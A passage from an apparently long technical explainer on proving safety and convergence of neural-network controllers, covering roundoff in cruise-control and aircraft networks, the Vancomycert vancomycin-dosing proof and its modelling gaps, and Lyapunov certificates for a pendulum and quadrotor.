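| Cruise control, any acceleration | 1.0 | 2.02 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 32 | 579 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 0.000064 | 18.92 min | 27.45 min | 42 | 655 |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 0.000064 | 15.75 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 656 |

The paper prints the aircraft bound as 25⁻³, which equals 0.000064. This is an odd way to write an error bound, so it may be a misprint.

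For the cruise controller with continuous output, using 31 bits throughout was not enough to guarantee an error below 1.0. The true error is probably much smaller than the bound, because Daisy's method assumes the worst case at every step and the computation involves over 12,000 weights and biases. Mixing numbers of different lengths helped little. The continuous controller used a mix of 31 and 32 bits and ran no faster. Teuber and colleagues report a saving of 3.66 percent of all bits, which is inconsistent with that mix, since even 31 bits everywhere would save only 3.1 percent. The controller with three actions uses 29 to 32 bits and runs 0.69 percent faster. The aircraft networks save 6.18 and 5.2 percent of their bits and run no faster.

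The cycle counts come from a compiler for FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits a designer can configure. Speed matters little in these cases, since 567 cycles take less than 6 microseconds at 100 megahertz and the cruise controller acts only every 0.1 seconds. The more useful result is that 32 bits are provably enough for the cruise controllers and 42 for the aircraft networks. An engineer who chose 32 bits for the aircraft out of habit would have no proof that they were enough. Daisy took 1.5 to 2 hours per network.

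The bound of 1.0 on the acceleration can cover roundoff, inexact brakes or both, so a designer has to decide how much of it to allot to each. If the fixed-point code uses all of it, the brakes have to be exact.

### Errors that flip a decision

If a network returns an acceleration, an error of 0.01 in its output changes the acceleration by 0.01. If the network instead chooses from a list of actions, the same error may have no effect or may change which action it chooses. The three-action cruise controller scores braking, holding speed and accelerating, and takes the action with the highest score. If the exact scores are 0.503 for braking and 0.498 for holding speed, and each computed score can be off by 0.01, the car may hold its speed when it should have braked.

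More precise arithmetic makes such flips rarer but cannot rule them out, because even the smallest error can change which action wins where two scores are equal. The proof therefore has to show that a flip is harmless wherever it can happen. With errors of up to δ in each score, any action whose score is within 2δ of the best can win, and the envelope has to permit every such action. The three-action network passed this test for δ = 0.01, and the check took about as long as the one without errors. The envelope did not need a separate robustness check, because it must be robust if a network passes this test. However, a bound on the score errors does not cover brakes that deliver less than the chosen action.

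The aircraft networks choose among nine advisories, and rounding that changes the choice can turn a climb into a descent. For the two networks that were safe in exact arithmetic, the proofs show that when the best scores differ by less than about 0.00013, every advisory that rounding could select is safe under the original envelope. Teuber and colleagues describe this robustness as limited. The restrictions of the original aircraft proof still apply, including the assumption that the intruder flies level and the exclusion of the "clear of conflict" advisory.

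### Verifiers that round

All these results depend on a network verifier, which also rounds its calculations. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out that even 0.1 and 0.2 have no exact binary floating-point representation, and warn that rounding can make verification unreliable.

The annual competition for network verifiers changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the specification up to a small tolerance. But a tolerance on the inputs changes the property being checked. For example, a network that computes x − 1 satisfies the property that its output is at most 0 for every x from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.00005 is also permitted, and its output is above 0, so one tool could prove the property while another refuted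 it, and both answers could count as correct.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with fixed versions of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and tools that reported a proof lose points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found it gets full points, but tools that reported a proof lose none. In the example, x = 1 is a permitted input with output 0, which is within the tolerance, so a tool that reports it as a counterexample still scores as many points as a tool that proves the property.

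Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise that does not remove the underlying problem, because the organisers' reference run also rounds. Keeping the software version fixed makes the verdict on a borderline point repeatable, but another version could give a different verdict.

Such discrepancies can be harmful. SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to each neuron's output, divides x by 1 + |x|. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it sometimes does in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, because rounding can make the denominator grow more than it should. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic misses this. Researchers have also built networks that detect the order or precision of a machine's floating-point operations and then behave differently from the network that the verifier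 analysed. The attack worked against every verifier they tested.

One response is to verify the rounded network itself, operation by operation. For networks with fixed-point or similar low-precision numbers, this problem is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe to be harder than the NP-complete problem for exact networks. The tools for it mostly check the network's inputs and outputs without modelling the plant, and they cannot read the polynomial conditions that VerSAILLE produces. Teuber and colleagues avoid the harder problem by verifying the exact network with a margin δ and using Daisy to show separately that rounding error stays within that margin.

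The margin also removes most of the ambiguity found in the competition, because a network that comes within δ of violating its specification fails the check. The margin does not make the verifier itself reliable. The study answered the linear queries with nnenum, which took part in the 2026 competition. If the fixed-point code used only half of the error budget, the other half could cover small mistakes in nnenum's arithmetic, but the method does not bound the size of those mistakes.

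## Antibiotic dosing: a proof over any number of doses

Cars, robots and aircraft respond to a command within seconds, but a drug can take hours to reach the blood and can stay there for a day or more. A patient who swallowed a dose ten minutes ago can have the same blood concentration as one who swallowed a dose yesterday, but only the first patient's concentration is about to rise. A controller that reads only the concentration cannot tell these patients apart. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves that a neural network can still choose any number of doses of the antibiotic vancomycin without taking the concentration past a toxic limit, provided the doses are far enough apart.

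Hospitals use vancomycin against severe infections, but too low a dose fails to cure them and too high a dose can damage the kidneys. Sirman and colleagues cite a hospital study that reported kidney damage in 31.7 percent of patients. Their network reads the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose of any amount every 12 hours. It has two layers of 128 and 64 neurons and learned from simulations in which a hand-written rule treated 50 patients for 24 days.

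### The peak of one dose

The study uses the simplest standard model of a drug in the body, which treats the body as a single container of volume Vd. The drug enters the blood at a rate set by a constant ka and leaves it at a rate set by a constant ke. At time t after a dose D, that dose contributes the concentration

```
C(D, t)  =  D·ka / (Vd·(ka − ke))  ·  (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))
```

The contribution rises while absorption is faster than elimination and then falls. The turning point is where the derivative is zero, which gives the time t* of the peak and its height:

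```
t*       =  ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke)
peak(D)  =  C(D, t*)  =  (D/Vd) · e^(−ke·t*)
```

Suppose ka is 1 per hour, ke is 0.1 per hour, the volume is 50 litres and the toxic limit L is 20 milligrams per litre (round numbers for illustration). The drug concentration from a dose then peaks after about 2.6 hours, and each 100 milligrams adds 1.55 milligrams per litre to the peak.

Let c be the concentration when the next dose is due, and let f(c) be the dose that the network chooses. The room below the limit is L − c, so the peak of the new dose must be at most that:

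```
for every c from 0 to L:   f(c) ≥ 0   and   c + peak(f(c)) ≤ L
```

With the numbers above, a treatment that meets this condition could run as follows:

| Time (h) | Concentration before the dose (mg/L) | Room below the limit (mg/L) | Largest permitted dose (mg) | Dose given (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 1,291 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 6.69 | 13.31 | 859 | 800 |
| 24 | 7.37 | 12.63 | 815 | 800 |
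| 36 | 7.57 | 12.43 | 802 | 800 |
| 48 | 7.64 | 12.36 | 798 | 750 |

A second dose of 1,000 milligrams would take the concentration to about 20.7. The condition is also somewhat cautious, because it counts all of the old drug although some of it disappears before the new dose peaks. After the largest permitted second dose, 859 milligrams, the concentration reaches only about 18.6.

### Induction on the number of doses

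The total concentration in the model is the sum of the contributions of all doses so far. Sirman and colleagues call this sum an overestimate because the body eliminates a drug faster when there is more of it. But elimination in this model is proportional to the concentration, so the sum already includes that effect and is exact. The theorem still holds, but without the extra margin they describe.

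The proof is by induction on the number of doses. Suppose that the total has stayed at or below L until a dose is due, and that it is c at that moment. From then on, two things contribute to the total:

- The earlier doses have all passed their peaks, so their contributions only fall. Together they stay at or below c.
- The new dose contributes at most peak(f(c)).

The total is therefore at most c + peak(f(c)), which is at most L by the condition. It is still at most L when the next dose is due, so the same argument applies to that dose. As with the robot's loop, a theorem about every finite number of doses also covers a treatment that never ends.

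The statement about the earlier doses is true only if the interval between doses is at least t*, which Sirman and colleagues assume. With the numbers above, 12 hours is ample. But suppose the network doses every hour. It first gives 1,291 milligrams, which will peak at 20. An hour later the concentration is 15.4 and still rising, but the condition permits another 296 milligrams, which would add 4.6 at its peak. The concentration then reaches about 24.4. Both doses met the condition, but the concentration the network read did not include the drug that the body had yet to absorb. A slow-release drug can cause the same problem at longer intervals. With ka = 0.05 and ke = 0.04, a dose peaks only after 22 hours.

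### Three tools and one specification

As in VerSAILLE, the closest earlier method, one part of the proof shows that the network meets the condition, and the other shows that the condition keeps the patient safe.

The network verifier Marabou, a successor of Reluplex, can do the first part because the condition, unlike the one for cruise control, is linear. For a given patient, the peak of a dose is the dose times a constant, so the condition involves only the sum of the concentration and a constant multiple of the network's output. Marabou checks the condition for all concentrations up to the limit, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kilograms.

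Rocq, formerly called Coq, does the second part. It is a proof assistant, which checks each step of a proof written by a person or another program. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the same proof but focuses on the tools. The proof takes about 1,200 lines and covers the calculus behind the peak as well as the induction. The exponentials in the peak formula are usually irrational, so Marabou's input can't represent them exactly. Marabou instead receives rational numbers slightly above or below them, and Rocq proves that these are valid bounds. Which bound is safe depends on whether ka or ke is larger. The paper's explanation swaps the signs of the two cases, but the specification that the tools read has them right.

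That specification is written in Vehicle, a small language for properties of neural networks. From one file, Vehicle generates the Marabou queries and the corresponding Rocq statements, and it can also generate a training objective that penalises violations. In the VerSAILLE studies, people had to match the two parts of the proof by hand, so a mismatch could go unnoticed.

Daggitt and colleagues also used Vehicle with three proof assistants other than Rocq (Agda, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra) on a car that must stay on a road in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. Let s be the latest reading and r the one before. If the network's steering command is always within 1.25 of r − 2s, the car's old position and speed cancel out of the equations. Its next position then depends only on the latest wind shift (up to 1), the sensor errors (up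 to 0.75 in total) and the network's deviation from r − 2s (up to 1.25), so the car stays within 3 of the centre of the road forever. Marabou only has to check that the steering command stays within 1.25 of r − 2s, which is again a linear condition.

### A network result that Rocq takes on trust

Vehicle passes Marabou's result to Rocq as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The axiom states that the network, which Rocq treats as an unknown function, meets the condition. A wrong axiom would not make Rocq's logic inconsistent, because some functions do meet the condition, such as the one that always returns zero. The theorem would be true of those functions but not of the network in the device.

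An error in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could therefore invalidate the guarantee without any warning from Rocq. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file, so it can detect whether the network was replaced after the check, but not whether the check was faulty. The part of Vehicle that connects it to training tools and verifiers has about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python, many times more than the core of KeYmaera X. Daggitt and colleagues consider a mismatch between Vehicle and the proof assistant unlikely because Vehicle's language is small.

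A better solution is for the verifier to output a proof that the proof assistant can check. Some network verifiers can already produce such proofs, and Imandra has a verified checker for them. Connecting these to Vehicle is future work. Loading the whole network into the proof assistant would also avoid the axiom, but Daggitt and colleagues report that earlier attempts in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra had trouble with networks of realistic size.

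### Drug already in the blood

Rocq checks that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem describes the patient. The theorem in *Vancomycert* correctly allows any starting concentration between 0 and the limit, since a patient may already have had vancomycin elsewhere. But in the formal definitions, this concentration only determines the first dose. The total is the sum of the doses that the network gives, so both the total and the concentration that the network reads before its second dose leave out the drug that was already there.

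Suppose a patient with the constants above starts at 10 milligrams per litre, and the network always gives the largest permitted dose. After 12 hours, the first dose contributes 4.3 and the starting drug another 3.0. The formal model leaves out the starting drug, so the network receives only 4.3 as input and gives enough to add 15.7. The modelled concentration stays below 20, as proved, but the patient's true concentration goes above 21.

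A real device would measure the true concentration, 7.3, and give a smaller dose. The argument behind the theorem still works for such a device, so the theorem needs only a small correction. The total should include a term c₀·e^(−ke·t) for the starting concentration c₀, and the network should read that total. After the first dose, the total is then at most c₀ + peak(f(c₀)), which the condition already limits to L, and later the starting drug declines like any old dose. The published proof establishes this stronger bound for the first dose before discarding the starting concentration. The corrected theorem still assumes that the body has absorbed the starting drug, and a tablet taken half an hour before the first measurement would violate that assumption.

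### Doses that count as zero

A patient exactly at the limit must not receive any more drug, so the condition requires a dose of exactly zero. This is hard to check with Marabou because it does not support strict inequalities. To prove that A ≤ B for every input, a verifier searches for an input with A > B. Sirman and colleagues therefore replaced ≤ with < in the properties, so that Marabou searches for A ≥ B instead. But this changes "the dose is never negative" to "the dose is always positive", and the researchers added a small constant to the network's output to make that true. As a result, the network cannot output the zero dose required at the limit.

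An appendix to the paper explains the workaround. Up to 99 percent of the limit, Marabou checks the condition as before, with <. Between 99 and 100 percent, it checks only that the dose is below a small number ε, and any such dose counts as zero. A Rocq proof shows that the two checks together imply the original condition.

That conclusion holds for a controller that replaces doses below ε with zero, but not for the network alone, since any positive dose given at the limit takes the patient over it. The device therefore needs a line of code that rounds those doses to zero, and the guarantee applies to the network together with that line, much as the cruise-control guarantee needed an emergency brake at very small gaps.

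The medical effect is probably negligible. The paper gives no value for ε, but with the constants above, a dose of 1 milligram adds at most 0.015 to a concentration of 20. A patient with those constants would also be close to the limit only at the start of treatment, since the concentration is always below 9 12 hours after a permitted dose.

### Patients the proof does not describe

The Rocq theorem treats the patient's temperature and white cell count as fixed for the whole treatment. In reality they change, but the argument still works as long as they stay within the ranges Marabou checked, because the induction uses the condition for only one dose at a time. However, the white cell range starts at 7.5, and a healthy adult's count is often around 5 or 6. A patient who recovers can leave the verified range, and from then on the proof no longer limits the dose. Lowering the bound and running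 Marabou again would fix this, if the network passes.

Marabou's check uses one value for the patient's volume Vd, although the simulator that produced the training data varied it with age and weight. Letting the volume depend on weight would make the condition nonlinear. If the check assumes 50 litres and a light patient has 35, each dose produces a peak 43 percent higher than the proof assumes. A hospital could avoid this by running the check with the largest peak per milligram that any of its patients might have. A network that passes is also safe for every patient with a lower peak per milligram, so the hospital need not repeat the check for each one.

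Elimination can also slow during treatment, especially if the drug damages the kidneys. If ke halves from 0.1 to 0.05 just as the network gives the 815 milligrams that the table permits at 24 hours, the concentration reaches about 20.3. The overshoot stays small because the network receives a new concentration measurement before each dose.

The larger mismatch is in how the patient receives the drug. The formula describes a swallowed drug, and Sirman and colleagues state that their method works for any oral drug, but hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections. The clinical model in nlmixr2's *Alqahtani 2018 vancomycin*, which describes 28 heart-surgery patients, uses a 30-minute infusion and two compartments instead of one, and elimination depends on kidney function. The induction should also work for such a model. Each infusion's contribution peaks when the infusion ends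 and then falls, so the requirement that each dose peak before the next would be even easier to meet. Only the peak formula and its proof would have to change.

### A patient who gets almost nothing

A network that always returns zero satisfies the condition. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections, because they trained it only to show that a network can meet the specification. Their simulator includes equations for how the drug lowers temperature and white cell count, but the Rocq proof does not use them.

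Part of this gap could be closed with the same tools. The concentration cannot fall faster than by elimination alone, so at least c·e^(−ke·T) of the old drug is left when the next dose is due after T hours. The new dose contributes C(f(c), T) by then, which is the dose times another constant. The requirement

```
for every c from 0 to L:   c·e^(−ke·T) + C(f(c), T) ≥ M
```

is therefore linear as well, and Marabou could check it. It would prove that the concentration never falls below M once the first interval is over. With the constants above, a network that fills all the room below the limit satisfies it for M = 6, while a network that gives nothing fails for every positive M. Whether such a concentration cures the infection is a medical question that a proof about this model cannot answer. Doctors test dosing methods in trials, as Deschepper (2026), in *Impact of model-informed precision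 dosing in adults receiving vancomycin via continuous infusion*, did at Ghent University Hospital with a randomised comparison.

### What the proof costs

A hospital or manufacturer might also object that such a proof takes too much work for most organizations. Sirman and colleagues concede that training the network, finding the condition and proving it sufficient take a lot of time, which they expect to limit industrial use. An earlier project, the verified C compiler CompCert, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

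But writing proofs now takes much less work. Kleppmann (2025) expected this in *Prediction* because a proof checker rejects any invalid proofs a language model produces. The strongest evidence so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October. In a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. In a talk published by Lean (2026), the project behind another proof assistant, the speaker described a 39,000-line verification that took 27 working days with Claude instead of an estimated five to six months, though people still had to supply the new proof strategies.

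The Rocq half of *Vancomycert* is tiny by comparison, and an AI system could probably write most of it today. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a Rocq proof closer to it in size, about a model of the company's payment rules. That proof took 4 person-weeks by hand in July 2025, and the company's engineers now expect AI agents to do more than 95 percent of such work. The calculus in the dosing proof is no obstacle either, since Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of far harder mathematics in 11 days.

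The savings are smaller for the specification. Claude could derive its specifications from existing tests, and the property was the same for every library, that the program exits normally without a crash or a memory error. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. Each proof is therefore a guarantee about one finite run on a processor whose behaviour engineers have defined exactly. A dosing controller runs indefinitely, so it has no final result, and nobody has defined exactly how a patient's body responds to each dose.

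Dalal found in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the definitions was harder than getting the proofs that depend on them. The weaknesses of *Vancomycert* are also in its definitions, which omit the drug already in the blood, use a formula for swallowed tablets and allow a dose of zero. An easier proof of the same theorem would not fix these errors. An AI system may well notice them if asked to look, but Rocq cannot reject them.

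Easier proof writing could help more with the need to trust Marabou. The Fermat proof depends only on the axioms of mathematics, while the dosing theorem also depends on Marabou's result about the network, which Rocq does not check. A checker that lets Rocq verify a network verifier's output is ordinary software with an exact specification, and these systems now write such software well. It would have to be built only once and would then work for every controller whose network property Marabou can prove.

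## An inverted pendulum and a quadrotor: proving convergence

The proofs about the cruise controller, the aircraft networks and the dosing network show that something bad never happens, which is also true of a car that always brakes or a network that never gives a dose. A controller that does nothing fails on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright on its pivot, because the rod falls over when the motor stops. Engineers want to prove convergence here, meaning that the rod swings upright and stays there from every starting state in some region. A quadrotor that has to return to a fixed point and hover poses the same problem with more variables.

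Let θ be the rod's angle from upright in radians and ω its angular speed. With a mass of 1 kilogram at the end of a 1-metre rod, and u for the motor's torque, the equations of motion are

```
θ′ = ω
ω′ = 9.81·sin θ + u
```

Gravity tips the rod further toward whichever side it leans. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses a pendulum with these numbers and a motor that can deliver up to 15 newton metres in either direction.

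### A quantity that falls along every run

The standard tool for proving convergence is a Lyapunov function. This is a function V of the state that is zero at the target, is positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run.

The hand-written controller u = −9.81·sin θ − θ − ω illustrates this. The sine term cancels gravity, and the other two act like a spring and a brake, which leaves ω′ = −θ − ω. The function V = θ² + θω + ω² changes at a rate of exactly −V, so it drops from 1 to 0.001 in 6.9 seconds. It works better than the energy (θ² + ω²)/2, which changes at the rate −ω² and so stops decreasing for an instant whenever the rod reverses direction.

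A network usually acts in rounds, so the discrete version compares one round with the next. Let g(x) be the state one round after x, and place the target at 0. The conditions are

```
V(0) = 0
V(x) > 0                     for every other x
V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)       for some fixed κ between 0 and 1
```

If κ is 0.1, V falls by at least 10 percent each round. If V starts at 1, it is at most 0.9ⁿ after n rounds. This bound first drops below 0.001 at n = 66, so V reaches 0.001 within 66 rounds, or 3.3 seconds if each round lasts 0.05 seconds.

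V must grow with the distance from the target for a small V to mean that the state is close. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) tests a type of network called a PLNet, whose structure guarantees this. With the paper's settings, V always lies between |x|²/8 and 2|x|², where |x| is the distance from the target, so V = 0.001 puts the state within 0.09 of the target.

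Unlike a ranking function, V may drop by ever smaller steps. It still falls below any positive value after finitely many rounds, which is enough for convergence.

The same function also gives an invariant set, the level set of all states with V(x) < ρ, as long as the decrease condition holds throughout that set. If x is in the set, then V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) < ρ, so the next state is in it too. In continuous time, a run could leave the set only by crossing its edge with V rising, but V is falling there. V therefore proves both that the system stays inside the set and that it gets closer to the target. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges. It contains every level set that passes this check, and researchers compare methods by how much of it they can certify.

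### Avoiding a forbidden set

A Lyapunov function proves safety only if one of its level sets contains all the starting states and no forbidden ones. For the robot that halves its distance p to the wall every round (k = 0.5), V = |p| is a Lyapunov function. It is also one for the robot with k = 1.5, which drives through the wall, because |p| still halves every round. The level set |p| ≤ 100 is invariant for both robots, but it extends 100 metres beyond the wall.

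If convergence does not matter, a barrier function proves safety alone. This is a function h that is zero or positive exactly on the safe states, and whose rate of change along the motion satisfies

```
h′(x) ≥ −α·h(x)     wherever h(x) ≥ 0
```

for some positive number α. Then h is never less than h(0)·e^(−αt), so it can't become negative. Unlike V, it may rise, fall or stay where it is, as long as it falls more slowly the closer it gets to zero. For a robot that adjusts its speed v continuously, h = p gives the condition v ≤ αp, which a robot that stands still also satisfies. Ladner and colleagues include a related benchmark, cersyve, in the 2026 network competition. For nine control tasks with two to six state variables, the verifier has to show that a learned safety function respects the safety limits and that no round leads out of the set it defines.

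Many tasks need arrival and avoidance together, and a reach-while-avoid certificate proves both with one function. It needs a threshold β, a fixed step ε > 0 and a function V with a lower limit such that

```
V(x) ≤ β                 for every starting state
V(x) > β                 for every forbidden state
V(g(x)) ≤ V(x) − ε       for every state with V(x) ≤ β outside the goal
```

V never rises above β on the way to the goal, so the system avoids every forbidden state. V can drop by ε only finitely many times, so the system reaches the goal. For the robot that starts at 100 metres, let the goal be the last metre before the wall, and let V be p in front of the wall and 200 behind it, with β = 100 and ε = 0.5. With k = 0.5, all the conditions hold and the robot arrives within 198 rounds, the same loose bound as before. With k = 1.5, the first round takes V from 100 to 200, so the certificate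 correctly fails.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used such certificates for a learned controller that docks a spacecraft, which has to reach the port without coming in too fast. One certificate for the whole approach is hard to train and verify, so they designed a sequence of them. These certificates don't cover what happens after arrival. A spacecraft that latches onto the port doesn't need that, but a pendulum also has to stay upright, and proving that it will takes a Lyapunov function.

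### Checking a curved region with boxes

A proof has to show that the decrease condition holds at infinitely many states. Neural Lyapunov control (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) trains a network controller together with a network for V, then checks the result with dReal, a general solver for formulas over the real numbers. Yang and colleagues (2024) instead used the network verifier α,β-CROWN, which is much faster because it runs on graphics processors. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to apply it to a range of control problems.

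The verifier proves statements of the form "F(x) > 0 for every x in a box", where F can combine several networks with the equations of motion. It bounds every operation in F above and below by linear functions. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input z lies between −1 and 2, its output is never above the line (2/3)(z + 1) and never below the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Working back from the output to the input, the verifier combines these bounds into a single bound, F(x) ≥ a·x + b, which holds on the whole box. The minimum of a·x + b is at a corner of the box, so it is easy to compute. If it is positive, the statement is proved for that box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half, where the linear bounds are tighter. This method is called branch and bound, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

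The robot with k = 0.5 and V = |p| shows why the bounds have to be linear functions of the state instead of plain ranges. We need to prove that V(p) − V(0.5p) is positive for p from 0.1 to 1. If we only use ranges, V(p) is at least 0.1 and V(0.5p) is at most 0.5, so we can only conclude that the difference is at least −0.4, and the check fails. The linear bounds are p and 0.5p, so the difference is 0.5p, which is at least 0.05, and the check passes.

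Level sets are curved, so they don't fit this format. Proving the decrease condition on an entire box B is usually too much to ask, because a box also contains states that no controller can handle. If the box allows angles up to π and speeds up to 3, and the rod is at 3.1 and moving outward at 3, it leaves the box within a fiftieth of a second whatever the motor does. The condition only needs to be true inside the level set. The tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore rewrites "if x is in the level set, then V decreases" as an "or":

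```
for every x in B:    V(x) ≥ ρ
                     or  ( V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x)  and  g(x) is in B )
```

The verifier can discard any piece of the box on which V is at least ρ throughout. On the other pieces, it has to prove the decrease and that the next state is still in B. Without the second condition, the system could jump out of the box in one round and land where the verifier hasn't checked V.

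In continuous time there are no jumps, but a run can still drift out through the side of the box where the level set touches it. The rewritten condition has two parts, with V′(x) for the rate at which V changes along the motion:

```
for every x in B:                   V(x) < c₁  or  V(x) > c₂  or  V′(x) ≤ −κ·V(x)
for every x on the surface of B:    V(x) > c₂  or  the motion does not point out of B
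```

### The last stretch before the target

The lower limit c₁ in this condition excludes a small core around the target. At the target, V is zero before and after the round, so the margin the verifier checks is also zero, and any slack in its bounds makes the check fail. Close to the target the margin is tiny, so the boxes have to be tiny too. In the robot example with plain ranges, a piece from a to b passes only if b is less than 2a. About ten pieces then cover the distances from 1 down to 0.001, but no finite number of pieces reaches zero.

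A proof with such a gap shows that every run from the level set V ≤ c₂ reaches the core V ≤ c₁ after at most ln(c₂/c₁)/κ seconds. The run then stays there, because V is decreasing wherever the state is on the core's boundary. Some earlier work excluded a small rectangle instead. V may rise inside the rectangle, so a run can leave it, but the run stays within the smallest level set that encloses the rectangle. If the controller acts in rounds, even a core defined by V needs an extra check, because the state could cross the boundary within a single round.

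Allowing a tolerance has a similar effect. An example program in the tutorial uses κ = 0.1 and accepts values of V(g(x)) up to 0.000001 above 0.9·V(x). V then settles at or below 0.00001 but may not converge to zero.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that a proof that leaves out a neighbourhood of the target does not show convergence to the target itself. Linear theory can usually supply the missing part. Suppose that one round takes x to 0.5x + x², and the verifier has covered everything except |x| < 0.1. There, |0.5x + x²| is at most 0.6·|x|, so the state shrinks by at least 40 percent a round and converges to zero. With several variables, the engineer replaces the closed loop near the target with its linear approximation, computes a quadratic Lyapunov function for it, and bounds the approximation error. If the neighbourhood lies within the area where this function still decreases, the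 two proofs together show convergence to the target. A ReLU controller is exactly linear near the target unless one of its neurons switches on or off there.

The controller also has to return exactly the right command at the target, or the system won't rest there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, argue that the 2019 method neglected this and that its convergence guarantee is therefore unsound. They subtract the network's output at the target from its output at every state, which makes the command at the target right by construction, though rounding on a real chip can make it inexact again.

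A disturbance that never stops, such as wind on a quadrotor, also makes exact convergence impossible for any controller. Wei and colleagues assume that friction acts on their pendulum and that an outside torque of up to 0.1 newton metres constantly disturbs it. They prove that V falls whenever the state is more than 0.3 from the target, so the rod ends up near upright and stays there.

### Training a controller together with its proof

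Finding a Lyapunov function V for the hand-written pendulum controller takes a few lines of algebra, but nobody can derive one by hand for a trained network with hundreds of weights. Researchers therefore train V as well, minimising a loss that is positive wherever V does not decrease from one round to the next.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli follow a typical training sequence. They first train the controller to imitate a classical linear controller, because joint training from random weights often fails. They then train V to fit this controller, and finally train the two networks together. During the last two stages, a search program looks for counterexamples by starting from random states and moving them step by step in the direction that increases V(g(x)) − V(x). It adds the counterexamples it finds to the training data. After training, a verifier checks the decrease condition on the whole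 region. If it finds more counterexamples, training resumes with those included.

This loop repairs a nearly correct pair of networks well but has trouble creating one. In the two-stage study by Li and colleagues, training on counterexamples alone never produced a certificate for a cart that balances a pole. They therefore added an earlier stage that estimates the region of attraction, using an idea from the mathematician Vladimir Zubov. The method sums the state's distance from the target over an entire run. This total is finite if the run converges fast enough and infinite if it never converges. Rescaling the total to between 0 and 1 gives a Lyapunov function that is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction. The training program picks states on both sides of the region's estimated edge and enlarges the training box as converging runs reach further out. Random sampling can't replace this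 selection, because the region found for the cart fills less than 1 percent of the box.

After the first stage alone, every simulated run of the cart converged, but the counterexample search still found violations and the proof failed. With both stages, all five training runs produced a V that proved convergence.

Training can also use the verifier's bounds. These depend smoothly enough on the weights that training can raise the lower bound directly, which produces networks that are easier to verify. According to the tutorial, verification for a quadrotor was five times faster after this kind of training than after training on counterexamples.

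### Results on the pendulum and the quadrotor

The two-stage study compares its method with that of Yang and colleagues and with one by Shi and colleagues (2024), who trained on the verifier's bounds. The figures below are average sizes of the region over five training runs, with the share of successful runs in brackets. The 2D quadrotor is a two-propeller drone that moves in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are its two position coordinates, its tilt, and the rate at which each changes.

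| System | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 71 (100%) | 488 (80%) | 2,947 (100%) |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 217 (60%) | 306 (40%) | 1,169 (100%) |
| 2D quadrotor | 2.3 (100%) | 45 (80%) | 6.6 million (100%, tested only) |

For the pendulum, α,β-CROWN proved the two-stage results in under 4 seconds, while dReal took about 25 minutes with the strong motor and 28 with the weak one. The size of the certified region depends heavily on the training. A strong motor can do everything a weak one can, so its largest possible region can't be smaller, yet Yang and colleagues' method certified a region three times as large with the weak motor.

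The quadrotor figure has much weaker support. A search found no counterexamples in the region of 6.6 million, but α,β-CROWN could not prove that V decreases there. It did prove, in 58 hours, that one level set, V ≤ 0.2, is invariant, which only requires checking a thin shell around its edge. This proves that a drone starting inside the level set stays there, but the study only tested whether it gets closer to the target.

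Wei and colleagues did prove the decrease for a 2D quadrotor, in about 8 minutes, but for a much smaller range. The drone starts within 40 centimetres of the target horizontally and 30 vertically, and a very weak wind accelerates it by at most 0.003 metres per second squared. Their model also lets the propellers push downwards, which most drones can't do.

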